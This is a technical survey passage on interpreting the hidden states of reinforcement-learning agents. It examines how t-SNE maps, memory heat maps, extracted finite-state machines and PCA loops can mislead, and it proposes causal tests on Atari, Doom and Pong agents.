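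The size of a cluster on a t-SNE map has no guaranteed meaning. If one cluster is ten times as spread out as another, t-SNE gives its points neighbourhoods about ten times as wide. The probabilities linking neighbouring points are then about the same in both clusters, so the clusters look similar in size. The gaps between clusters are also unreliable, because once the probability linking two clusters is close to zero, moving them further apart hardly changes the objective that t-SNE minimises. Which clusters end up next to each other can depend on the random starting positions, and a different perplexity can produce different clusters from the same data.

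t-SNE can distort even a very simple shape. Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, ran a standard version of t-SNE on a line in three dimensions. The random start left the line tangled, and the later steps could not untangle it. A game is somewhat like a line, because one screen usually leads gradually to the next, so a break in the map may not reflect any break in the agent's activity.

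### Maps of Space Invaders and Breakout

In 2015, Mnih and colleagues published a t-SNE map of their DQN agent's last hidden layer in *Nature*. They recorded the layer's activations during two hours of Space Invaders and coloured each point by the future reward the network predicted. Screens that looked alike tended to be close together, as were some that looked different but had similar predicted rewards. Mnih and colleagues took this to mean that the network had learned to group states by expected reward. They also made a map that included states from a person's games. The human and agent states formed similar structures, which suggests that the layer's representations also generalise to play unlike the agent's own. They did not alter the game or the network.

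Part of the pattern was bound to appear. In DQN, the last hidden layer h leads to the action values in a single linear step:

Q(s,a) = wₐ · h(s) + bₐ

It follows that |Q(s,a) − Q(s′,a)| is at most ‖wₐ‖ × ‖h(s) − h(s′)‖. Two states with nearly identical activations must therefore have nearly identical values, so any map that keeps neighbours together will show smooth patches of colour, even if the network is untrained. But states with equal values need not have similar activations, so the interesting part of the result is that some dissimilar screens appear close together. A map of the same screens made with an untrained network would have shown how much of that came from learning.

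Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016), in *Graying the black box*, inferred much more from maps of this kind. They recorded 120,000 states from each of three Atari games, with 512 activations per state. They reduced the activations to 50 dimensions with PCA, then ran t-SNE. They coloured the points by hand-coded features, such as the position of the ball or whether a clear column ran through the bricks, and drew arrows from each state to the next.

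In Breakout, they saw a two-level policy. In three of the clusters, the agent was digging a tunnel on the left, and it stayed in those clusters until the tunnel was finished. It then moved to four other clusters, where it kept the ball above the bricks as much as possible. They called the first group an option, the technical term for a skill with its own starting and stopping conditions. In Seaquest, they identified a skill for refilling the oxygen supply. In Pacman, the clusters corresponded to the number of pellets left, and the agent seemed to visit the four bonus pellets in a fixed order.

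Some of these claims have support that does not depend on the t-SNE map. A chart of when the Pacman agent collected each bonus pellet shows that it took them at very specific times, and the recorded games show that the Seaquest agent never explored the bottom of the screen.

The claim that the agent has a tunnel-digging skill relies more on interpreting the clusters. Destroyed bricks do not return until the next screen, so the game allows a change from "no tunnel" to "tunnel" but not back. Any agent that opens a tunnel will show this one-way change, even if it merely tends to hit the ball to the left. Foley and colleagues' PPO agents had similar habits. Zahavy and colleagues could have opened a tunnel elsewhere, or refilled the one on the left, to see whether the agent's behaviour changed to match.

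Zahavy and colleagues ran several checks on an automatic version of the analysis, which treats each cluster as one large state and each passage between clusters as a skill. This version grouped points by their two t-SNE coordinates and the network's value estimate, so any distortion in the map carried over into the skills. The team also tried using the activations without t-SNE, but settled on the map because it was fast and gave "nice results".

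None of 10,000 models built from random clusters did better than the chosen model, but this is a very weak test. Neighbouring moments in a game resemble each other, so grouping the raw screens would probably beat random clusters too. The clustering also used an extra rule that favoured keeping consecutive moments together. The model's values agreed closely with the network's, but the network's value estimate was one of the three coordinates that defined the clusters.

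In their most demanding check, Zahavy and colleagues tested their model on new games. They built it from 100 games, estimating separately how the agent moved between clusters in the best and the worst of them. They then followed 60 other games and raised an alarm when the agent's path started to look more like the bad ones. Games without an alarm scored above the average for all 60, by 36% in Breakout, 20% in Seaquest and 4.7% in Pacman. So the clusters contain information about how a game is going, which an observer can use to predict a bad result whether or not the agent uses it to choose a move. The related *Visualizing Dynamics* (2016), by Ben Zrihem, Zahavy and Mannor, draws a graph of skills on top of the t-SNE map and scores it by likelihood, which also measures how well a model fits recorded play.

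A toy example from Zahavy and colleagues shows how much clusters can depend on the choice of coordinates. An agent on a grid walks to a ball and back. When they clustered its positions, the clusters did not match these two skills, because the outward and return routes overlapped. They then mirrored the return route, replacing (x, y) with (2L − x, y), where L is the width of the maze, and the clusters matched the skills, although the agent's behaviour had not changed. They argue that DQN learns a similarly helpful transformation by itself, which is plausible, but tidy clusters in a diagram are not enough to establish it.

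### A clustered map from nearly equal distances

Zahavy and colleagues describe the clusters in the Atari maps as compact and well separated. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) proves that a t-SNE map can look this way even when the original data are barely clustered.

Bergam and colleagues measure clustering mainly with the silhouette score. For each point, let a be its average distance to the rest of its own cluster and b its average distance to the nearest other cluster. The score is (b − a) divided by the larger of the two, averaged over all points. A score of 1 means tight clusters far apart, and 0 means no real separation. Their main theorem is that for almost any data set with clusters, and any fraction ε, however small, there is another data set whose silhouette score is ε times as high, yet t-SNE can produce exactly the same maps from both at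 every perplexity. They call the second data set an impostor.

An invented case with four hidden states shows how to build one. The states form two pairs. The distance within a pair is 1, and the distance between any two states from different pairs is 3. To make the impostor, add 99 to every squared distance, so that 1 becomes 100 and 9 becomes 108. With 2σ² = 4, the two data sets compare as follows:

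| | Original | Impostor |
|---|---|---|
| Distance within a pair | 1 | 10 |
| Distance between pairs | 3 | 10.39 |
| Silhouette score | 0.67 | 0.04 |
| Probability of a state's partner | 0.787 | 0.787 |
| Probability of each other state | 0.107 | 0.107 |

States from different pairs are three times as far apart as partners in the original, but only 4% further apart in the impostor. The probabilities are the same because adding 99 to every squared distance multiplies each term in the formula's numerator and denominator by e^(−99/4), which cancels. t-SNE uses only these probabilities to draw the map, so it treats the two data sets alike. The best map puts each pair on a single spot, with the two spots about 2.5 units apart. This map matches the probabilities exactly, giving a divergence of zero, and has the maximum silhouette score of 1.

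Independent noise spread over hundreds of units adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance between states. Moving each state about 7.04 units along a new dimension of its own has a similar effect. Any two states then differ by 7.04 in two of the new dimensions, which adds 2 × 7.04², or about 99, to their squared distance. Bergam and colleagues point out that t-SNE can benefit from ignoring this addition, since real clusters may be buried in noise. But it also means that the clusters on a map may account for only a small part of how an agent's hidden states differ.

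A second theorem concerns data whose points are all nearly the same distance from one another, as is often the case in high dimensions. Any two maps that t-SNE can produce can come from two such data sets that differ by an arbitrarily small amount. Bergam and colleagues took 200 points that were all the same distance apart and changed the squared distances by at most about 1%. Different changes produced strikingly different maps.

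Real clusters can also disappear from a t-SNE map. Bergam and colleagues took 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions and added one point at the average of all the others. The clusters vanished from the map. In so many dimensions, the average is closer to almost every point than the points are to each other, so the added point became the nearest neighbour of almost all of them. A PCA plot of the same data hardly changed.

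t-SNE can also hide outliers. Bergam and colleagues proved that, with many points, no finished t-SNE map can show a single point further from the rest than a little over three times the width of the rest (or three map units, if the rest are less than one unit wide). In practice, the distance was usually much smaller. In a sample of 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the fraudulent records in with the ordinary ones, while PCA kept most of the fraudulent ones apart. t-SNE could hide an agent's rare states in the same way, such as its response to an unusual emergency.

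These proofs show what can happen, often with data constructed for the purpose, so they don't show that the Breakout clusters are false. The exact equality between original and impostor also no longer holds if PCA is applied before t-SNE, as Zahavy and colleagues did. But when Bergam and colleagues applied PCA first to 1,000 points in 100 dimensions, data sets with very different degrees of clustering still gave similar maps. Anyone with the recorded activations can check whether the Breakout clusters are real by computing the silhouette score in the original 512 dimensions.

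### Why the earlier proof still holds

Linderman and Steinerberger had proved something that sounds like the opposite, that t-SNE recovers well-separated clusters. Their proof covers the opening phase of the algorithm, known as early exaggeration, which multiplies all the P values by a constant α so that neighbours attract each other more strongly. They assume that any two points in the same cluster have a P value above a certain minimum, that α and the step size h are in a suitable range, and that all the points start very close together on the map. Each cluster then shrinks exponentially fast until its diameter is at most

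c · h · (α Σ Pᵢⱼ + 1/n)

where c is a constant and the sum covers a point's links to other clusters. If those links are weak, the cluster ends up as a tiny ball. Two clusters could in principle land on the same spot, but with random starting positions this is extremely unlikely.

The two results are compatible. Linderman and Steinerberger show that clustered data will produce a clustered map, while Bergam and colleagues show that a clustered map can also come from data that is only faintly clustered.

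Linderman and Steinerberger define clusters by the P values, without reference to the original distances. An impostor has the same P values as the original, so it meets their definition whenever the original does. In the example with four states, each state's nearest neighbour is its partner in both data sets. The map shows this correctly, but it doesn't show whether the other states are three times as far away or only 4% further. Someone looking at a Breakout map could therefore correctly conclude that tunnel-digging states are more like each other than like the rest, and still be wrong to think that the network switches sharply from one mode to another.

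### A maze that t-SNE redrew

*Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (Touati, Rapin and Ollivier, 2023) directly compares how a map looks with how well the agent performs. It studies agents that learn about an environment without any reward and must then pursue a new goal with no further training. In one environment, a maze with four rooms, the agent had to reach 20 different goals.

Most of the methods that Touati and colleagues compared begin by learning a list of features φ(s) for each state s. The agent also learns to predict its successor features, the discounted total of the features it will encounter under a given policy. When it receives a goal, it approximates the reward as a weighted sum of features, r(s) ≈ φ(s) · w, and uses the successor features to find actions that make this sum large. They compared ten ways of learning φ with forward-backward representations, a method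 that learns features and predictions together.

They then made t-SNE maps of the features. The table gives some of the results, with average maze scores over ten runs on one of three sets of exploration data:

| How the agent learns its features | t-SNE map | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder: compress and rebuild the state | Redraws the maze | 4 |
| Transition model: predict the next state | Redraws the maze | 8 |
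| Contrastive: bring states from the same stretch of play together | Redraws the maze | 736 |
| Forward-backward representations | Redraws the maze | 710 |
| Laplacian: find patterns that change slowly from step to step | Unreadable | 707 |
| Random features | Nearly a circle | 9 |

The agent almost never reached a goal using features from the autoencoder or the transition model, even though their maps clearly showed the maze. It did well with the Laplacian features, whose map made no visual sense. Counting the methods left out of the table, five maps on this set of data showed a recognisable maze, and three of those methods scored above 700. Five maps were unclear, and two of those methods scored above 500. With so few methods, that difference means little. On the other two sets of data, the autoencoder and the transition model again scored no more than 15, while the Laplacian method scored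 432 and 571. Touati and colleagues concluded that performance does not appear to be correlated with whether the map preserves the maze's shape.

They have a good explanation for the failures. The agent's position in the maze is already two numbers, x and y, so an autoencoder can reconstruct its input by copying them. A plot of x and y looks like the maze. But the agent can only represent rewards that are weighted sums of its features, and ax + by is always largest at an edge, so no choice of a and b gives a reward that peaks in the middle of a room.

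Better features can look less like the environment. Suppose the agent moves around a ring of n positions, and its two features at position s are cos(2πs/n) and sin(2πs/n). To reach position g, it can use the features of g as the reward weights. The reward at s is then cos(2π(s − g)/n), which is highest at g, wherever g is. Laplacian features are a version of these waves for mazes with more complicated shapes, and they do not look like a floor plan.

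A simple calculation distinguished successful methods from failed ones better than the maps did. Touati and colleagues calculated the share of the features' independent directions with more than negligible variance. In the maze, this share was 100% for all five methods that scored above 500 and between 15% and 38% for the five that failed. But it is not a general test of quality. In a task with a four-legged robot, the transition model was among the best methods with a share of only 15%. Touati and colleagues also note that a method could reach 100% by adding useless features.

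The autoencoder's features contained the agent's position, and places close together in the maze were also close together on the maps, which had no obvious distortion. But the features were in a form that the next stage of the agent could not turn into a route.

### Swapping the cluster and keeping the rest

An Atari network could have real clusters in its activations that make no difference to its play. In Breakout, DQN's last layer turns 512 activations into four action values. The choice of move depends only on the differences between those values, and these depend on at most three directions in the 512-dimensional space. Two clusters could be far apart in the other 509 dimensions, and that separation would not affect any action.

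In a network without memory, swapping the last hidden layer's states between moments of play, within and between clusters, can't show whether the agent bases its actions on the clusters. The action depends only on that layer, so an agent given the hidden state from another moment does what it did at that moment, which is already in the recordings. If the agent usually moves left in cluster A and right in cluster B, swapped states will produce those moves even if the network bases them on something that merely accompanies the clusters.

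A more informative test swaps only part of the hidden state. Write a state in cluster A as h = μ_A + d, where μ_A is the average of the cluster and d is whatever sets this state apart from the others in it. An experimenter can replace the average and keep d, which gives μ_B + d, or keep the average and take d from another state in A. The two possibilities predict different results:

| | Average replaced with B's | d replaced from within A |
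|---|---|---|
| The agent chooses its move by cluster | Switches to the move typical of B | Makes the same move |
| The agent ignores the cluster | Makes the same move | Often makes a different move |

The agent in the earlier PCA example had two units and moved right whenever the second was positive. Suppose its states now form two clusters, centred on (0, 0) and (10, 0), and the second unit varies between −1 and 1 in both. The agent moves right in state (0, 0.5). Replacing that state's cluster average with the other cluster's gives (10, 0.5), and the agent still moves right. Replacing d, the state's deviation from its cluster average, with that of a state whose second unit is −0.5 gives (0, −0.5), and the agent moves left. A t-SNE map would probably show the two clusters clearly, but the agent's move depends on the variation within them.

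For DQN's last hidden layer, part of this test needs only arithmetic. Replacing cluster A's average activation, μ_A, with cluster B's, μ_B, changes the value of action a by wₐ · (μ_B − μ_A), where wₐ is the vector of output weights for that action. The change is the same for every state in cluster A. If it is also the same for all four actions, the replacement never changes the agent's move. For earlier layers, the experimenter has to run the rest of the network.

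The clusters should come from the original activations rather than from the t-SNE map, or the map's distortions will affect the test. The test also needs a comparison with shifts of the same length in random directions, because any large enough shift may change the agent's move. Some of the resulting states may be impossible in normal play, for example if they give a negative value to a unit that never goes below zero.

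Testing for a sub-goal requires editing the hidden state over more than one move, because DQN recomputes that state from the latest frames at each step, so a single edit affects only one action. To test the tunnel-digging skill, an experimenter could start from a game in which the left tunnel is already open and replace the hidden state at every step with the average of the digging clusters. If those clusters represent the aim of digging on the left, the agent should go back to sending the ball there. If they only encode which bricks remain, the edit might have no effect or might just make the agent play badly.

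## Doom and Atari: reading a recurrent agent's memory from plots and diagrams

Unlike DQN, a recurrent agent carries its hidden state forward as a memory. This memory is harder to picture than a game screen, where pixels have fixed places and form things a viewer can recognise. Memory units acquire meaning only through training, their order is arbitrary, and two agents trained on the same game may use them quite differently.

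Each value in the memory also depends on everything the agent has seen so far. Most of the Doom and Atari agents below use a gated recurrent unit, or GRU, which updates the memory like this:

hₜ = (1 − zₜ) ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + zₜ ⊙ h̃ₜ

Here h̃ₜ is a candidate memory computed from the current input and the old memory, and zₜ sets how much of each unit the candidate overwrites. If zₜ stays at 0.1, about 12% of a unit's old value is left after 20 steps. If zₜ stays near zero, the unit can hold its value for a whole game, so the cause of its value at step 400 may be an image from step 12, useful or not. *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade* (2025) reports that agents with memory assign value to irrelevant parts of their history, which can corrupt their choice of actions.

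### A heat map of memory in Doom

Jaunet, Vuillemot and Wolf (2019) built *DRLViz*, an interactive display for exploring such a memory. Their example agent plays a navigation task in ViZDoom, a research platform based on the game Doom. The agent, the walls and four items start each game in random places. The agent has to collect a green armour, a red armour, a health pack and a blue "soul-sphere", in that order. It gains 0.5 points for each correct item, but loses 0.25 and dies if it collects a wrong one. The agent has only a 90-degree view, so it could use its memory to keep track of which items it has collected and where it has seen items and walls.

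The memory has 128 units with values between −1 and 1, and one further layer turns them into probabilities for five moves. The heat map has a row for each unit and a column for each step, so a game of the maximum 525 steps has 67,200 cells. Positive values are orange, negative values are blue, and values near zero are grey. Timelines underneath show facts from the simulator, such as when an item is in view. A t-SNE plot shows the memory at each step as a dot, and drawing a loop around some dots selects the matching columns of the heat map.

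Users can sort the rows, for example by total activation. But a unit's activation can differ from its influence, as in the PCA example. A unit at 0.9 that adds the same amount to the score of all five moves has no effect on the current choice, while a unit at 0.1 with large, unequal weights may determine it. Jaunet and colleagues nevertheless describe the most active units as the ones most involved in decisions, and argue that modern training methods make high activations very unlikely in unused units.

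### Three experts read the display

Three researchers from two laboratories tried the tool on 20 recorded games. Each had a ten-minute demonstration and about 35 minutes to explore. One of them, Expert 1, had designed the agent and the task and helped develop the tool, so he was not an independent tester.

Expert 1 found two units that were blue while the agent looked for the soul-sphere and grey earlier in the game. He interpreted them as flags recording that the agent had the health pack. Expert 2 found a unit that became active when the agent first saw the health pack, and interpreted it as a flag for having seen the pack. Expert 3 began with a cluster on the t-SNE plot that covered the steps from the start of a game until the green armour came into view. He took the cluster to represent the goal of getting that armour. All three rated the t-SNE plot as the most useful view.

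The experts concluded that the agent dealt with one item at a time and stored which items it had collected rather than the positions of all the items it had seen. The table separates what the recordings show from what a test would have to change.

| Reading | What the recordings show | A change that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Two units record that the agent has the health pack | They change around the time of the pickup and then hold their values | Give them those values before the pickup |
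| A cluster represents the goal of getting the green armour | Its states come from consecutive steps before the armour appears | Restore the cluster's average memory after the pickup |
| The agent ignores the soul-sphere until it has the other items | At an early encounter, the saliency map is dark on the sphere and the memory hardly changes | Delete the sphere at that moment and see whether the agent moves differently |
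| The agent did not store a dead end | It went into the same one twice | Erase its memory after the first visit and see whether it returns more often |

Some of these readings look doubtful even without a test. Expert 1's two units became active four steps before the agent picked up the health pack, which is odd if they record the pickup. They may instead respond to the health pack being close. The t-SNE cluster is also weak evidence of a goal, because a GRU copies much of its memory from one step to the next, so consecutive steps tend to be close together whatever the agent is doing. The change in input when the armour comes into view could be enough to start a new cluster.

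Looking at more games helped Expert 3 revise his interpretation of one unit. It was blue until the green armour appeared and orange afterwards, so he first thought it recorded whether the agent had seen the green armour. In another game, which began with no armour in view, the unit started out grey. He realised that the blue had coincided with the red armour being in view, and decided that the unit recorded seeing either armour, and also whether the agent had collected the green one. Grey was therefore informative, although the display treats it as low activity. His unit and Expert 2's both seem to carry information about items the agent had seen but not yet collected, which fits poorly with the joint conclusion.

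Jaunet and colleagues write that the tool may be unable to confirm or refute these findings, which they describe as hints for forming hypotheses to study by other means.

### Switching off half the memory

Jaunet and colleagues did change an agent's memory in one experiment, but with a different task and a larger memory. The agent had to keep collecting health packs to survive, and its memory had 512 units. They ranked the units by activation and multiplied the less active half by zero. These are the averages over 100 games:

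| | Full memory | Half memory |
|---|---|---|
| Steps survived | 503.98 | 493.92 |
| Health packs collected | 37.56 | 37.88 |
| Poison collected | 4.28 | 4.66 |
| Health | 81.47 | 81.61 |

The agent survived for 2% fewer steps and otherwise did about as well. Jaunet and colleagues suggest that it had at least 256 non-essential units. This seems right for the score on this task, but the test was mild, because the units they switched off were already the closest to zero. They give no results for switching off the more active half or a random half, so the experiment does not show that activation is a good guide to importance. They also don't report a run with no memory, which would have shown how much the task depends on memory.

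*Visual Analytics for RNN-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes DRLIVE, a later tool that lets users examine the memory of recurrent Atari agents and perturb the model in the same interactive display.

### Testing whether the Doom agent stored positions

The experts' conclusion about positions is a claim that something is missing from the memory, and a display of single units is poorly suited to showing that. A network can spread information over several units. Suppose that x is an item's position, c is some unrelated quantity, and two units hold

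h₁ = c + x/2 and h₂ = c − x/2

If x is spread evenly between −0.2 and 0.2, and c between −0.8 and 0.8, x accounts for only about 1.5% of the variance in either unit. Both rows of the heat map would appear to follow c, even though h₁ − h₂ equals x exactly.

A probe, a small model trained to predict some fact from the hidden state, could find this. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) applies linear probes to the memory of an agent that flies a simulated drone. On the paper's measure of decodability, the drone's position scored 0.80 to 0.86 and the distance to the nearest intruder scored 0.72, compared with 0.91 for the agent's next action.

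For the Doom agent, the probe should predict the direction and distance of items that the agent has seen but can no longer see. It should be trained on some games and tested on others, alongside a second probe that gets only the current image. If the memory gives no better predictions than the image, the experts are probably right.

Even if the probe succeeds, the agent may not use the information. To test this, a researcher could let the agent see the red armour before it collects the green one, then move the red armour while the agent can't see it. After picking up the green armour, an agent that relies on a stored position should head for the old spot. An agent that relies only on a record of which items it has collected should search as if it had never seen the red armour.

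Testing the two supposed health-pack flags requires editing them directly. When the agent has both armours but not the health pack, a researcher could set the two units to the values they take after it collects the pack, and hold them there. If the agent uses these units to choose its next target, it should go for the soul-sphere. Taking the sphere too early ends the game, so the effect would be easy to count. Changing two other units by the same amount would serve as a control.

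### Turning memory into a diagram of states

A diagram with a handful of states would be much easier to read than 128 coloured rows. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, convert a recurrent agent into a Moore machine. This is a finite list of states, each labelled with an action, and a table that gives the next state for each combination of current state and observation. They proceed as follows:

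1. They run the trained agent and record its memory and the features its network extracts from each screen.
2. They train two autoencoders, one for the memory and one for the features. Each has to squeeze its input through a narrow layer whose units can only be −1, 0 or 1.
3. They insert both autoencoders into the agent's network, so that everything passes through these discrete codes. If the agent then plays worse, they retrain it to match the original's action probabilities.
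4. They run the new network and list every code that occurs. Each distinct memory code becomes a state, and each distinct feature code becomes an observation.
5. They apply a standard minimisation algorithm, which merges states wherever it can do so without changing the machine's actions.

A code with 64 such units could take about 3 × 10³⁰ values, but only about 380 occurred in Pong.

Koul and colleagues first tried the method on artificial tasks for which they knew the smallest machine that solves each one. One task needed no memory, another could be solved only by counting steps, and a third required both memory and observations. They recovered exactly the known machine in 11 of 12 runs. This shows that the networks had solved the tasks and that minimisation works, but not that the networks were organised like the known machines. In one run on the third task, for example, the machine had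 85 states before minimisation and 10 afterwards.

In Pong, minimisation reduced the machine to three or four states, and it still achieved the perfect score of 21. In the three-state version, each observation always led to the same state, whatever the previous state. Koul and colleagues concluded that the agent was reacting to the current screen and needed no memory. They found the opposite in Bowling and Freeway, where the machine had only one observation symbol and so ignored the screen. The method worked less well in Breakout, where the score fell from 773 to around 400, partly because the machine never pressed the button that restarts play after the first wall is cleared.

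### One decision in Pong

Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, argue that minimisation makes these machines harder to understand, because the algorithm merges states whenever the logic allows, even if they occur in very different situations. In one minimised Pong machine, four frames that look unrelated to a person led to the same state.

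Danesh and colleagues therefore start from the full machine and simplify only the drawing. They replace a run of states that always follow one another with a single arrow, and they unroll loops that the agent goes round a fixed number of times. This leaves the decision points, where the next state depends on the observation.

Danesh and colleagues' Pong agent scored 21 by repeating a similar "kill shot" for each point. Its full machine had 384 states, but the simplified drawing had one decision point. The agent reached this decision point once per point and then entered one of three loops. To find out what determined which loop it entered, they applied a version of integrated gradients to the features that separate the branches, with one screen as the baseline for the other. The map highlighted the ball and the tips of the paddles.

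The two screens were almost identical. The ball starts in a very slightly different place in odd and even rounds, and the agent was branching on that difference. A viewer would probably conclude instead that the agent was watching the ball to pick a shot.

To see whether the choice mattered, Danesh and colleagues removed branches one at a time, beginning with the least used. Whenever the machine would have taken a deleted branch, they made it take the most common one instead. If the score did not drop, they kept the deletion. In Pong, they could remove every branch but one, which left a fixed sequence of moves that still scored 21. This lends some support to Greydanus and colleagues' untested idea that their own Pong agent had learned a precise series of actions.

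The table shows the number of decision points in some of the machines at each stage.

| Game | States in full machine | Decision points | After pruning | States in minimal machine | Decision points in minimal machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, larger codes | 384 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Pong, smaller codes | 383 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Boxing | 1,274 | 0 | 0 | 19 | 19 |
| Space Invaders | 1,700 | 102 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
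| CartPole | 7 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Lunar Lander | 1,426 | 195 | 184 | 41 | 41 |

All seven Atari agents could be pruned to a fixed sequence without losing points. So could stronger agents trained with another algorithm, R2D2, including one that scored about 390,000 in Seaquest, where the original agent scored 2,580. The last two rows are control tasks with some randomness, and in these, decision points remained after pruning. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, the remaining decisions depended on the pole's speed and angle, as one would hope.

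The Atari games were deterministic, so a fixed sequence of actions that wins once will always win. Danesh and colleagues reply that a network won't necessarily learn such a sequence just because one exists, and most of their machines did branch before pruning. But pruning only tests whether the score depends on a branch. The Pong agent did choose its loop by the position of the ball, even though the choice didn't affect the result.

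When Danesh and colleagues tried Atari games with randomness, the state machines consisted mostly of long sequences of states that rarely overlapped between games. They suggest that their method may be inadequate for these games, or that the agents may really have stored many fixed patterns and matched each new situation to the nearest one.

### The same actions from different memories

Koul and colleagues described a Pong agent that needs the screen but no memory, while Danesh and colleagues described a similar agent that can follow a memorised sequence without the screen. Both descriptions are consistent with perfect play, and a small invented example shows how.

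Suppose a deterministic game always lasts six steps, with six different screens, and the agent's moves are up, up, down, up, down, down. One state machine has two states, "up" and "down", and uses the current screen to choose between them. Another goes through six states in a fixed order and ignores the screen. Both reproduce the recorded moves perfectly. An algorithm that looks for the fewest states will pick the first machine, and its diagram will suggest that the agent doesn't use memory, even if the network is counting steps.

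The second row of the table shows a similar case. The full Pong machine had no decision points, so the screen never affected which state came next. After minimisation, all three states were decision points. The minimisation algorithm introduced the dependence on the screen, because it can fill in combinations of state and observation that never occurred.

The full machine also can't show whether the network reads the screen or counts steps, since in a deterministic game the same screen always appears at the same step. A researcher could test this by showing the original network the same screen twice. In the invented game, repeating the second screen would make a screen-reading agent go up again, while a step-counting agent would go down.

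Koul and colleagues have an argument for taking the full machine seriously as a description of the network, because their method inserts the discrete codes into the network itself, whereas earlier methods built a separate imitation. But retraining can alter the network, and minimisation then discards the states the network actually passed through. Saulières classes both teams' machines as surrogate models, which imitate an agent's decisions. An earlier survey, also titled *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022), states that the agent acts as if it were following the machine but does not work that way internally.

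Even if two controllers choose the same actions in every recording, they may act differently elsewhere. In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) trained small recurrent controllers to do arithmetic on an unlimited grid by imitating an expert's moves. They also constructed false controllers that match the expert on every sum with numbers of up to three digits but stop too early on longer ones. The false controller for binary addition needs only 14 states, three more than the expert. They proved that no general procedure can take any two such controllers and give an input length such that, if the controllers agree on all inputs up to that length, they agree on every input. They could prove that the machines they extracted for their own tasks were correct, but extending the proof to the neural networks required a further assumption about how the networks' memory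 behaves on new inputs.

None of this is a problem if the extracted machine replaces the agent. In *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) train a recurrent network, extract a finite-state controller that mimics it, and calculate exactly how well the controller will perform in a known environment. They treat the network as a black box, and their guarantee covers only the controller.

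## Loops in PCA plots: when a shape is a mechanism and when it is an artefact

An agent's memory usually changes only a little from one step to the next, so a PCA plot of it tends to show a path rather than separate clusters. Sometimes the path closes into a loop. PCA can produce smooth curves, and even loops, from data with no rhythm, so a viewer who sees a loop may wrongly conclude that the network has an internal rhythm or repeats the stages of a plan.

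### Smooth curves from random steps

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out what PCA does to a random walk, in which each position is the previous one plus a random step:

xₜ = xₜ₋₁ + ξₜ

If a random walk has independent steps that average zero, and the space has many more dimensions than the walk has steps, any two steps are almost exactly at right angles. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance between two points on the walk is then proportional to the number of steps between them. A PCA plot depends only on the distances between points, so all such walks give practically the same plot.

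For a long walk of n steps, the position on component k at step t is proportional to cos(πkt/n), and the component's share of the variance is 6/(π²k²). This gives:

| Component | Share of variance | Running total | Waves over the whole walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.8% | 60.8% | ½ |
| 2 | 15.2% | 76.0% | 1 |
| 3 | 6.8% | 82.7% | 1½ |
| 4 | 3.8% | 86.5% | 2 |
| 5 | 2.4% | 89.0% | 2½ |

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein say that the first two components explain about 80% of the variance, but their formula gives 76%. Their figure of about 95% for the first 12 is right. One line of their derivation divides by the total for a walk whose average has not been subtracted, but they then rescale the shares to add up to 1, which corrects the formula. Their simulation of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched the predicted waves almost perfectly.

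A plot of the first two components is a parabola, because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1. A plot of the second and third crosses itself and forms a loop, although the random walk never returns to an earlier position. So a loop can come from pure noise even when its two components explain over a fifth of the variance.

If a random walk returns to its starting point, its first two principal components plot as a circle. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein note that one of the matrices in their proof exactly describes a closed walk. Applying the same calculation to that matrix gives components in pairs, a cosine and a sine of the same frequency, with equal variance. Each component in the first pair explains 30.4% of the variance. Plotting one against the other gives the circle, so a ring in a PCA plot shows at most that the path closed.

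A recurrent network also forgets, which a plain random walk does not. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein studied a forgetful version:

xₜ = (1 − α)xₜ₋₁ + ξₜ

This resembles the GRU's update when the gate overwrites a fixed share α of the memory at each step. With α = 0.0001, the curves over 1,000 steps were almost identical to those of a random walk. They were visibly different at 0.001 and unrecognisable at 0.1. The artefact is therefore most likely when the memory changes slowly compared with the length of the recording.

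A curve in a PCA plot can be meaningful even if it looks like a random walk. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) uses PCA to plot how networks change during training and finds turning points in the curves. The paper warns that random walks also have turning points, and it treats the trend as meaningful only because the networks' error on unfamiliar data, measured separately, followed the same trend.

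### Waves from smooth or delayed signals

Non-random data can also produce these waves. In *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (*PNAS*, 2023), Shinn showed that they appear when data change smoothly over time or space, or when data contain several slightly shifted copies of one signal. In a commentary on Shinn's paper, *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best* (2023), Dyer and Kording call the resulting patterns "hallucinated structure".

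Smoothness produces waves because each component has to be uncorrelated with the ones before it. If a recording changes slowly, the first component, which captures the most variance, will usually change slowly too, such as a gradual rise from beginning to end. The second has to capture as much of the remaining variance as possible without correlating with that rise, and a pattern that falls and then rises again does this well. The third needs another turn, and so on, which produces a series of waves of increasing frequency even if nothing in the data repeated.

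Delays can produce a loop in the main plot. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* gives a simple derivation for brain recordings. Suppose that every neuron responds to an event with the same brief pulse z(t), but neuron i has its own strength aᵢ and a small time shift τᵢ. Then

yᵢ(t) = aᵢz(t + τᵢ) ≈ aᵢz(t) + aᵢτᵢz′(t)

The neurons now appear to share two signals, the pulse z and its slope z′, although there was only one pulse. If the pulse is a bell curve, z = exp(−t²/2), the pair (z, z′) traces a closed loop from near (0, 0) through (0.61, 0.61), (1, 0) and (0.61, −0.61), then back towards (0, 0).

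In the brain recordings, researchers measured the neurons in different sessions, which partly caused the shifts. A researcher can record all of an agent's memory units at once, so any delays between them are real. But if some units respond to a coin slightly later than others, the plot may still show a loop even if the network has no oscillator or repeating plan.

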